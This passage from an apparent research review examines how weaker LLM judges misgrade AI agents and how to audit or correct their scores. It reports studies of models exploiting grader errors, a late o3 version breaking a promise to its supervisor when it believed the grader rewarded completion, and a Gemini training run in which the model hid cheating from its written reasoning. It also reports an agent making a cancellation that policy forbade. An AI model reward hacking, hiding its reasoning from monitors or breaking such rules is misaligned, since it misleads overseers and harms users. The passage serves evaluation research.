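Mahmoud and colleagues' results are direct evidence of this problem when a team chooses between versions of a model. In all four of their main runs, the training judge gave its highest score to the last version or one very close to it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the stronger models' scores had peaked much earlier. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the medical model was at its best after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. A team that picked the version with the highest judge score would have released the worse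 version.

### What agents learn about their graders

An agent may also learn something more general than how to exploit one weakness. Training could teach it to do the task well, or to do whatever its grader rewards. Both produce the same behaviour while the grader is right, so good results in training don't show which one the agent has learned. The behaviour differs when the grader makes a mistake that the agent can recognise. An agent that has learned to do whatever its grader rewards would exploit a new judge's errors as soon as it worked out what they were, without needing trial and error.

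In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

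| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers used harmless choices of coding style to test whether the later version simply acts more readily on anything it reads. Over the course of training, the model increasingly sided with the grader when the documents set the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, but its behaviour changed comparatively little when they set two other parties against each other.

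Learning to cheat appears to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 points on average, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests. So a judge whose errors reward cheating might teach an agent to look for other errors, though the study did not test this with a judge's natural mistakes.

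Training can also teach an agent to hide what it does. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning by letting it affect the reward. During the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

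This was a small run that Google did not use for any released model, but it illustrates a risk for any judge that bases rejections on an agent's written reasoning. The agent can avoid rejection by changing either what it does or what it writes, and the judge rewards both equally if it can't tell the difference.

Neither study isolates the effect of a weak judge. Højmark and colleagues varied how much training the model had received and what it believed about its grader, but not how capable the grader was. In Google's case, the problem was that the reward depended on the reasoning at all, and a more capable grader might have caused the same change.

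### Learning only from rejections

False acceptances cause most of the harm in training, so one response is to stop rewarding accepted work. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* for cases where rejections are much more reliable than acceptances. Software tests are an example, because any failure proves that a program is wrong, but a wrong program can still pass a few tests.

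The NOPO method makes rejected attempts less likely and gives accepted ones no direct reward. Two adjustments stop it from pushing the agent in arbitrary directions. The push against a rejected attempt weakens once the attempt is less likely than it was under the original model. The method also scales the push by the share of attempts at the same task that the judge accepted. If the judge accepted none, the method makes no update, because rejections alone don't indicate what the agent should do instead.

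The researchers trained two small Qwen models on coding and logic tasks with automatic checks, and on maths problems judged by a language model. The table gives the share of problems for which at least one attempt was correct.

| Test of the 4-billion-parameter model | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 attempts, average of five benchmarks | 46.9% | 48.9% | 52.9% |
| 16 attempts, maths with a model as judge | 73.8% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
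| 1 attempt, coding contest problems | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 512 attempts, coding contest problems | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO helps the model produce at least one correct solution in many attempts, but GRPO is much better at getting the first attempt right. For an agent that submits one patch, the first attempt is usually the one that matters, unless a reliable check can pick the best of several.

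The method's advantage over GRPO was smallest when a language model was the judge, and for the 8-billion-parameter model GRPO did slightly better. The method could safely learn from the judge's rejections, since 96–97% of them were correct. But the judge rejected only 9–13% of the wrong solutions, so the method had little to learn from.

Other judges' rejections may not be that reliable, and they tend to become less reliable as the agent improves. The judge in the introductory example rejected 10% of successful runs and 40% of failed ones. When the agent succeeded on 60 of 100 runs, 73% of those rejections were right. If the agent improves to 90 successes and the error rates stay the same, the judge rejects 9 successes and 4 failures, so only 31% of its rejections are right. Training only on rejections would then mostly penalize successful runs.

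Another option is to take some verdicts from a source that is nearly always right. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. Where the faulty checker alone would have made performance level off, using the perfect one on one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent it. Where performance would have collapsed, they needed the perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the model still learned to trigger the false acceptances, but it also gave correct answers. For tasks that need a judge because nobody can write tests, the trustworthy verdicts would have to come from people or a much stronger model, and getting them for half of all training steps would be expensive.

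## Measuring a judge's errors and correcting its scores

Most teams can't get a trustworthy verdict on every run, but they can usually get a few hundred by having an engineer review a sample of patches or write tests for some of the tasks. These verdicts show how often the judge makes each kind of error, so the team can try to correct the judge's scores instead of replacing the judge. The correction can work well when the checked runs come from the agent being scored, but it often makes the score less accurate when they come from an earlier version of that agent.

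### The correction formula

Rearranging the earlier formula for the judged success rate (the false acceptance rate plus J times the true rate) gives:

true rate = (judged rate − false acceptance rate) / J

The judge in the introductory example accepted 78% of runs, with a false acceptance rate of 60% and a J of 0.30. The formula gives (0.78 − 0.60) / 0.30 = 0.60, which is the agent's true success rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

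Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the inputs. If sampling noise puts the judged rate at 80% instead of 78%, the corrected rate rises from 60% to 67%. With a J of 0.10, the same two-point error would move the corrected rate by 20 points.

### Why a fixed judge can misstate an improvement

A judge's error is differential when its rate depends on which agent produced the work. This kind of error can distort a comparison between agents even if the judge never changes. Suppose a new version of an agent raises the true success rate from 58% to 60%. The judge accepts 90% of good work from both versions, but it accepts 60% of the old version's bad work and 66% of the new version's. This can happen when a stronger agent's failures are harder to spot.

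| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 58.0% | 60.0% | +2.0 |
| Judged success rate | 77.4% | 80.4% | +3.0 |
| Corrected with the old version's error rates | 58.0% | 68.0% | +10.0 |

The raw comparison is off by 1 point and the corrected one by 8. The raw comparison is closer because its two errors partly cancel. With a J of 0.30, it measures a real gain of 2 points as only 0.6, which is 1.4 too low, but the extra false acceptances add 0.06 × 0.40, or 2.4 points. The correction restores the real gain to 2 points, but it also divides the 2.4 points by 0.30, which produces an error of 8 points.

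Li shows that this holds in general. Correcting scores with the old error rates removes the shrinkage but also divides the differential part of the error by the old J. When two versions are close, there is little real difference to shrink, so the correction mainly magnifies the differential error.

Differential error can also reverse a comparison. If the false acceptance rate in the example fell from 60% to 55%, the judge would accept 76.0% of the new version's runs, so the new version would look worse than the old one even though it is better.

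A judge's errors do much less harm when they don't depend on which agent it is judging. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) simulated a judge for the multiple-choice test MMLU that gave the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It ranked the models almost perfectly. Using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models, even though Llama answers 79% of the questions correctly.

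A judge that agrees with human labels on 90% of an agent's runs can still score that agent up to 10 points too high or too low. Without knowing more about the errors, a team could trust the judge's ranking of two such agents only if their scores were more than 20 points apart.

### Twenty upgrades of coding agents

Li measured how much this matters for release decisions. Before reading any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive agent versions, such as mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5 and with GPT-5.1. With three judges, that makes 60 comparisons, which aren't independent because they share agents and tasks. The projects' tests showed a clear improvement in nine pairs and no clear difference in the other eleven.

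Relying on the judges instead of the tests would have changed a team's conclusion in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In eight, the judge's verdicts showed a clear improvement that the tests couldn't confirm, and in three they missed one that the tests showed. One update to an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the success rate on the tests by 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6, both with intervals that excluded zero. The eight upgrades weren't necessarily bad, since six of them had a small gain on the tests too, but the judges would have made the team more confident in them than the test results justified.

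In Li's simulations, a judge with no differential error would have disagreed with the tests in about a third of comparisons, more often than the real judges did, because shrinkage makes real improvements look inconclusive. The real judges tended to favour the newer version, which was usually better, and this probably offset some of the shrinkage. A team can't rely on this bias, because the next version may be worse.

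The judges did much better at ranking all 35 agents, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 against the tests. Many of those agents have very different true rates, whereas half of the upgrades changed the true rate by less than five points.

Li then corrected each new version's score with the error rates measured on the old version. The correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse and raised the mean error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. In 35% of the comparisons, it produced a success rate below 0% or above 100%, which Li had to clip to that range.

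Some of this damage is amplified sampling noise, since the judges' median J on these pairs was only 0.19 to 0.38. But the correction multiplied the mean error by about 1.7 in simulations without differential error and by 5.2 in the real data, so noise alone can't explain the damage. The size of the effect depends on the judge. The error rose from 3.5 points to 5.2 for Claude Opus 5.5, which finished only part of the verdicts, and from 4.3 to 6.7 for the judges of web agents.

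*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result on the same web agents. Fitting a calibration on some agents and applying it to another improved the predictions in all eight tests. But the paper measured improvement by the Brier loss, the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the outcome. A calibration can lower that loss by removing a judge's general leniency and still get the difference between two agents wrong.

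### Using labels from the agent being scored

Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowed error rates. The evaluator labels a random sample of the agent's own runs, then uses the judge to check whether the sample was easier or harder than the rest. Suppose a judge accepts 78% of 10,000 runs. In a labelled sample of 100, 63 runs succeeded and the judge accepted 80. The sample seems slightly easier than average, so the estimate should be a little below 63%:

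estimate = 63% + *w* × (78% − 80%)

A weight *w* of 1 gives 61%. For a judge with the error rates in the introductory example, the weight that minimises random error is about 0.42, which gives 62.2%. The best weight approaches zero as J approaches zero, so a useless judge does little harm.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that if the labels come from a different agent, the method must use a weight of 1/J to be right on average. That weight is 3.3 for this judge, and it turns the method into the correction formula. The amplification therefore comes from sharing labels between agents, and a better formula can't remove it.

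Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
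| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates ranked the wrong model higher, with high confidence. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference identified the better model but overstated the gap. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from wrong ones.

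Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the values differ before sharing a calibration. This check can detect a case like this one, but passing it is weak evidence that a shared calibration is safe. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, even though the two models were practically tied.

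Small changes in a judge's error rates are also hard to detect. A team would need about 1,000 labelled failures from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 60% to 66% in the earlier example, and with that many labels it would hardly need the judge.

### Why a weaker judge saves few labels

Dorner and colleagues ask how much any such method could gain in principle. They compare the precision a team gets from its human labels plus unlimited judge verdicts with the precision from the labels alone. If 100 labels plus the judge give the same precision as 150 labels alone, the judge has multiplied the effective number of labels by 1.5. They prove that this multiplier is at most 2 when the judge performs worse than the agent.

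The theorem assumes that labels and verdicts are yes or no and that the labelled runs are a random sample. It applies only to methods that are right on average whatever the judge's error rates are, and that use only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the tasks. "Performs worse" means that the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the agent succeeds.

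Prediction-powered inference with the best weight cuts the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² times what the labels alone would give, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of an estimate, to show that no method of this kind can do better. The multiplier is therefore at most 1 / (1 − ρ²).

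It remains to show that ρ² is at most one half. Dorner and colleagues do this by checking cases, but a shorter argument follows from their proof for judges that give scores:

1. Let *p* be the agent's success rate, and let *r* be the chance that a run succeeded given the judge's verdict on it. There is one value of *r* for accepted runs and another for rejected ones. The share of the variation in outcomes that the verdicts leave unexplained is 1 − ρ² = average of *r*(1 − *r*), divided by *p*(1 − *p*).
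2. Someone who sees only the verdict and guesses whether the run succeeded can follow the verdict, reverse it, always guess success or always guess failure. Following the verdict is wrong at least 1 − *p* of the time, because the judge's agreement is no higher than *p*. Always guessing success is wrong exactly 1 − *p* of the time. The other two are wrong at least half the time, which is no better, since *p* is at least one half.
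3. The best guess for a given verdict is wrong with a chance equal to the smaller of *r* and 1 − *r*. That is never more than 2*r*(1 − *r*), because the larger of the two is at least one half. So the average of *r*(1 − *r*) is at least (1 − *p*)/2.
4. Putting this into the first step gives 1 − ρ² ≥ 1/(2*p*). The multiplier is then at most 2*p*, which can't exceed 2.

The last step gives a stricter limit for agents that often fail. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time and the judge agrees with the labels no more than 60% of the time, combining 100 labels with the judge's scores gives an estimate at most as precise as one from 120 labels alone.

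A judge may not help much even when the theorem doesn't apply to it. The judge in the introductory example agrees with the reference outcome on 70% of runs, which is more often than the agent succeeds, but its multiplier is only about 1.14. Judges can be more useful when the agent usually fails and the failures are easy to see. In the earlier example, 26 of 100 web runs succeeded, and the judge accepted 22 of those and 10 of the failures, which gives a multiplier of about 1.8.

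In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities helped somewhat. The theorem allows larger savings where checking is far easier than doing the task, or where a team has enough data to train a specialised judge.

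### Labelling both versions on the same tasks

In a paired audit, a team draws a random sample of tasks and gets the reference outcome for both versions on each. Only the tasks where the outcomes differ affect the comparison, so variation in difficulty between tasks largely cancels. If the versions succeed on 60% and 65% of tasks and their outcomes differ on a quarter of them, the team needs a little over half as many labels as with a separate set of tasks for each version.

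Evaluators can then use the judge's verdicts to adjust the result, as in prediction-powered inference, but for each task they use the difference between its verdicts on the two versions instead of a single verdict. The estimate is right on average no matter how the judge's errors differ between versions, because both versions have labels.

Li simulated such audits on the 20 coding upgrades. With 80 labelled tasks, the 95% interval was 14.9 points wide without the judge and 14.2 with it, or about 5% narrower. Giving the judge full weight instead of the best weight widened the interval to 19.8 points. For the web agents, using the judge narrowed the interval by 13%. Concentrating the labels on tasks where the judge's two verdicts differed was no better than labelling tasks at random.

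The savings are small because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. A judge can get a good overall J by judging those tasks correctly and still add nothing to the comparison. Judges may also be less accurate on the tasks where the outcomes differ. On the web data, their J was 0.55 on those tasks and 0.67 on tasks where two agents had the same outcome.

Even a well-run audit has limited statistical power. Suppose two versions of an agent have different outcomes on 25% of tasks, and their success rates differ by five percentage points. Li calculates that to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a pool of 300 tasks, a team must label about 217 of them without a judge, or 202 with one as informative as the typical web judge. If the team wants to know which version will do better on future tasks, it must label about 778 tasks without the judge or 613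 with it, more than the pool contains.

Very small audits also give misleading intervals. With 20 tasks, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference about 90% of the time. Li suggests auditing at least roughly 40 tasks. Intervals computed from the judge's verdicts alone contained the true difference 80% of the time.

### Methods that model or limit the judge's errors

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the results from a panel of judges in *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and the same models judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled all the feedback from six of the models. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

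A majority vote keeps this leniency, because most of the judges are lenient. Jain and colleagues therefore used a minority veto, which marked feedback invalid if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. That raised the share of invalid feedback caught from 19% to 31%. A veto by any single judge would have caught more than 70%, but it could have rejected as much as 42% of the valid feedback. All 14 judges accepted the rest of the invalid feedback, so no veto could have caught it.

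Their other method, regression correction, estimates the success rates and judge error rates that best explain how often each judge accepted each model's feedback. It uses the labelled models to constrain these estimates, and it doesn't try to correct individual verdicts.

| Method | Largest error in a model's estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote | 14.8 points, or 4.8 after repairing missing verdicts |
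| Veto by four judges | 2.8 points |
| Regression, no labelled models | 15.8 points |
| Regression, five labelled models | 1.2 points |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because five of the six labelled models had success rates between 92.8% and 95.4%. Predicting each model's rate by averaging the other five would give an average error of only about 2.3 points. Labelling five of the models also took some 200 hours of work. The regression assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every model, which Li's and Fiedler's results contradict, so it may work for models as similar as these but fail for a much stronger new one.

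Li found that combining judges helped only when their errors favoured different agents. In customer service, one judge favoured GPT-4o and the other three favoured Claude, and requiring three of the four to accept cut the error in the comparison to 2.7 points for airline tasks and 0.5 for retail. On the coding upgrades, all the judges were more lenient with stronger agents, and the differential error remained after a majority vote.

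Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, keep a judge's estimated error rates within limited ranges when labels are scarce. Suppose a judge accepted 12 of 20 labelled failures. The method calculates a 75% range for the false acceptance rate, here about 47% to 71%, and another for the rate at which the judge rejects good work. It then finds the success rate that best fits the labels and the unlabelled verdicts while keeping both error rates inside their ranges. If a true rate lies outside its range, the estimate is biased, which Shen and colleagues accept in return for less random variation. The mean squared error fell by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they modelled confident and unconfident verdicts separately. The labels come from the model under evaluation, so the method doesn't depend on old error rates, but it estimates only one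 model's success rate, not the difference between two models.

Old human judgments can still help evaluate a new model if the method accounts for their limits. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a judge's comparisons of a new model's answers to place the model on a scale built from past human comparisons. It proves that more comparisons by the judge can't remove the uncertainty in the human scale, so scores that depend on that scale stop getting more precise once the judge's comparisons far outnumber the human ones.

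### Whether a good benchmark score makes a good judge

Teams often choose a judge by its accuracy on a benchmark of labelled runs. Wang, Gu and colleagues (*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, 2026) tested whether that accuracy predicts how well a judge ranks agents. They collected 931 runs by four agents on tasks from six phone benchmarks, with human labels of success, and scored the runs with 30 judges (six methods, each with five models). For each judge, they compared its ranking of the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark with the ranking based on the human labels.

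| Measure of the judge | Correlation with how well it ranks |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 |
| Share of good runs accepted | 0.74 |
| Share of accepted runs that were good | 0.00 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the acceptance rate on good runs and the rejection rate on bad ones. It equals (1 + J)/2, so J predicts the ranking equally well. Precision, the share of accepted runs that were good, didn't predict the ranking at all. A judge that accepts only a few obvious successes has high precision but can be useless for ranking.

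The correlations probably make benchmark accuracy look more useful than it is for comparing versions, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and ranking on the same runs. The 24 combinations also mix easy and hard benchmarks, so a judge can score better partly by telling which benchmark is easier. When they picked the best judge on five benchmarks and tried it on the sixth, it ranked between 1st and 9th of the 30 and was on average 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge there. That's good enough for choosing a judge, but it doesn't mean the judge can distinguish agents with similar success rates. On the web-agent data, *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* found that GPT-4o-mini's verdicts put GPT-4o first, while the experts' labels put Claude first, with a success rate only 1.7 points higher than GPT-4o's.

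Wang and colleagues also used some of the judges to train a 7-billion-parameter phone agent, a rare test of training on tasks with many steps.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy of the source | Agent's best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own checker | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| Judge using GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| Judge using GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Judge using Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% |

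The more accurate sources produced better agents. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but Qwen accepted more failures, which may be why its agent did worse. However, the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

A benchmark score can also mislead if the labels measure the wrong thing. *GAUGE* (2026) found that people's approval of customer-service agents was unrelated to whether the agents completed the task. A judge could therefore closely match people's satisfaction and still rank the agents wrongly on task completion.

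### What an evaluator should report

An evaluator should say what counts as success and where the labels come from, since Li's customer-service results depended on whether success included following company policy. The report should also name the judge's model and describe its prompt and what information it had. Fiedler recommends stating whether the scores are raw or corrected, how any correction was made, and whether the versions shared any labels. The report should explain what uncertainty each interval covers, because an interval that ignores the uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates will be too narrow.

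For a comparison of two versions, the most useful figures are the counts for each version separately. An invented audit of 200 tasks, with rates close to those in the earlier example, could look like this:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 116 of 200 (58%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Successes the judge accepted | 104 of 116 (90%) | 108 of 120 (90%) |
| Failures the judge accepted | 50 of 84 (60%) | 53 of 80 (66%) |
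| J | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Runs the judge accepted | 154 of 200 (77%) | 161 of 200 (80.5%) |

The report should also state how often the two versions had different outcomes on the same task. If the new version alone succeeded on 20 tasks and the old version alone succeeded on 16, the gain is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +8. The team can't yet say that the new version is better, even though the judged success rate rose by 3.5 points.

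## Which changes to the judge reduce its errors

An audit measures how often a judge is wrong but does not correct the judge. To reduce the errors, a team has to change what the judge receives, how it works, or which decisions it makes alone. Many of these changes lower one kind of error but raise the other. Researchers have tested few of them with a judge clearly weaker than the agent.

### Giving the judge the right answer

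A judge that solves the problem itself and compares answers goes wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. Giving it a reliable reference answer prevents these errors because the judge then only has to compare the agent's answer with the reference.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 answers that six models gave to finance, maths and reasoning questions. Analysts marked each answer correct or incorrect, and five of the models then judged the answers with different kinds of reference answer. The table shows how well three of these judges agreed with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

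| Judge | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

With human-written reference answers, the small Qwen model was a better judge than GPT-4o using its own answers as references (0.63 against 0.52). When the judges had to pick the better of two answers, GPT-4o with its own references did better than Qwen with human-written ones (0.64 against 0.56). Without references, GPT-4o scored only 0.47 on this task.

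References helped most on questions the judge could not answer correctly. On those, GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.21 to 0.67, compared with a rise from 0.46 to 0.59 on questions it had answered correctly. Using its own incorrect answers as references raised agreement only from 0.21 to 0.24.

Some of the answers Qwen judged came from a stronger model, GPT-4o, which answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, compared with Qwen's 46%. But the kappas combine answers from all six models, so they don't show whether a reference helps as much when the gap between the judge and the model it judges is widest.

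*Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect on olympiad-level maths. Small judges that had the worked solution agreed with human experts more closely than any larger judge without it. The gap in ability was probably small here too, because the small models' own solutions beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at least as often as GPT-4o's did.

A wrong reference makes the judge reject correct work. When Krumdick and colleagues put errors into the references, agreement fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 without a reference. References from unrelated questions did not cause a similar drop. In practice, 15 of 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent. A person doesn't have to write the reference, however. GPT-4o answers that people had checked worked about as well as human-written ones (0.61 against 0.69, a difference that could be chance).

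An agent's task rarely has a single right answer. A correct patch can differ from the maintainers' patch in every line, and a judge that compares the two may reject it because of those differences. A description of the required result, such as a cancelled order and one refund of $40, leaves the agent free to choose how to achieve it.

### Guidance when nobody knows the answer

Even without a reference answer, a judge can receive information that the judged model lacks. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues list four kinds: guidelines for rating the particular question, human ratings of other models' answers to it, search results, and written descriptions of images.

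Researchers tested guidelines on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 questions with two answers each, where the judge has to choose the answer that people preferred. The guidelines raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller of two Google models, from 82.1% to 88.0%, about the same as the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro without guidelines (88.1%). The gain is probably somewhat inflated because the researchers derived many of the guidelines from rated answers in the same benchmark. In a separate test on questions about images, extra information did not reduce the judge's preference for its own answers.

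The most useful guidance for a gate is what the user has authorised. In Yang and colleagues' maintenance tasks, adding the missing rules to the requests reduced both errors. Those rules were short and dealt with the action in question, and a long policy document can have a very different effect.

### A fixed rule beside the judge

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) recorded 2,160 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as the agents. In one, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation, which the airline's policy forbids. The agent cancels it anyway and the exchange ends politely, so the judge passes the conversation.

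Two annotators labelled 120 of the conversations. In 11, the agent changed the database when it should have refused, and 55 were correct in every respect. Im compared several judges with a fixed rule that makes no model call and checks only whether the task called for a database change and whether one happened.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes accepted (of 11) | Correct conversations rejected (of 55) |
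|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 2 |

The rule's perfect score on forbidden changes is unsurprising, because Im counted a case among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, which is exactly what the rule detects. The annotators found 53 failures of any kind in how the agent handled the database, and the rule caught 24 of them. In most of the other 29, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 34 of the 53 without the policy and 51 with it.

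If those 53 conversations count as bad work and the 55 correct ones as good, J is about 0.42 for the rule, 0.44 for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy and 0.23 with it. The policy made the strong judge much stricter and worse at telling good work from bad. It hardly affected the weaker judges, which still accepted nearly everything. Li's GPT-6 Sol, which also had the policy, was similarly strict.

GPT-4.1 mini was weaker than one of the two agents, but 11 cases are too few to show whether that mattered. Model size alone made little difference, since GPT-4.1 judged almost the same way as GPT-4.1 mini.

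The rule's main drawback is that it requires knowing whether each task calls for a change, which the benchmark records. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request, but an airline may allow one cancellation and forbid another, depending on the fare. In such cases, the company would have to write the conditions as code that looks up the booking, like the rules that Reddy and colleagues gave their airline agent.

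### Gates that never receive the deciding fact

Im also placed a gate, run by GPT-4.1 mini, before every database change. The gate read a digest of the last 20 messages in the conversation, each cut to 800 characters. If the digest exceeded 6,000 characters, it was reduced to 8 messages.

In one retail conversation, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result. The gate rejected a legitimate change to the order five times, mostly because nothing in the digest confirmed that the order was still pending. The system then ended the conversation. In another conversation, the digest no longer included the customer's identity check, and the agent gave up after three rejections.

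Almost 60% of the retail tool results exceeded the digest's 800-character limit, so the gate often worked from incomplete evidence. With GPT-4.1 as the retail agent, Im compared runs without gates to runs with every safeguard switched on. In 17 pairs of runs, the agent did the right thing only without the safeguards, and in 4 only with them. The difference is not significant after correction for multiple tests, and Im did not measure how much of it the digest caused. The gates did not significantly reduce forbidden changes.

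A stronger model would have received the same digest and might have rejected the same requests. The fix is to store exactly what the judge receives and check that it contains the facts the verdict depends on, which costs less than using a stronger model.

### Judges that run code and open files

Some evidence exists only outside the conversation. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives the example of an agent that types the right formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window before saving the file. Every screenshot looks correct, and the failure is visible only in the saved file. The paper's judge can therefore open files, query databases and run commands on the agent's machine, but it can't change anything. Read-only access matters because some direct tests would do damage, such as issuing a refund to see whether it works.

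*WeaveBench* (2026) uses a similar judge, built on GPT-5.5, to score agents that operate a computer. The judge opens each file the agent produced, compares it with the task's requirements and returns to suspicious steps in the trajectory. One author spot-checked the verdicts.

The best evidence that tools reduce both missed faults and false alarms comes from OpenAI's code reviewer, which *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes. When GPT-5 could see only the changed lines, it found many serious faults but also raised many false alarms. When it could also see the whole project and run code, it found more serious faults and raised fewer false alarms.

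Other studies report mixed results. Mohammadi cites an experiment by Zhuge et al. in which a judge that inspected intermediate work did better than an ordinary judge. You et al. compared five tool-using judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly measure which answer people prefer, and tools may not help much in judging that.

Judges with tools can also make ordinary mistakes. *AJ-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a maths paper and rename its file `answer.html`. The judge searched for the file and reported that it did not exist, but the system recorded a pass. In another case, the agent made an irrelevant edit to a faulty program. The judge could inspect the code but did not know enough about the subject to find the real fault.

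A capability gap would produce mistakes like the second one, but none of these studies isolates the gap's effect, and OpenAI's reviewer uses the same underlying model as the coding agent it reviews.

### Tuning a reviewer to raise fewer false alarms

OpenAI also trained its reviewer to comment less often on things that don't matter. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will ignore or switch off a tool that wastes their time, even if it finds real faults. They would have the reviewer report a finding only when this quantity is positive:

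P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that fixing a real fault early saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is worthwhile if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If fixing the fault early would save only 10 minutes, the chance must exceed 75%. A reviewer that follows this rule reports doubtful warnings about serious faults but not about style.

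The drawback is more false acceptances, because the reviewer does not report some real faults. Trębacz and colleagues describe the loss as modest. They recommend the opposite setting for training, where a judge should catch as many mistakes as possible and some oversensitivity does little harm. A judge with a single threshold would therefore work badly for at least one of the two purposes.

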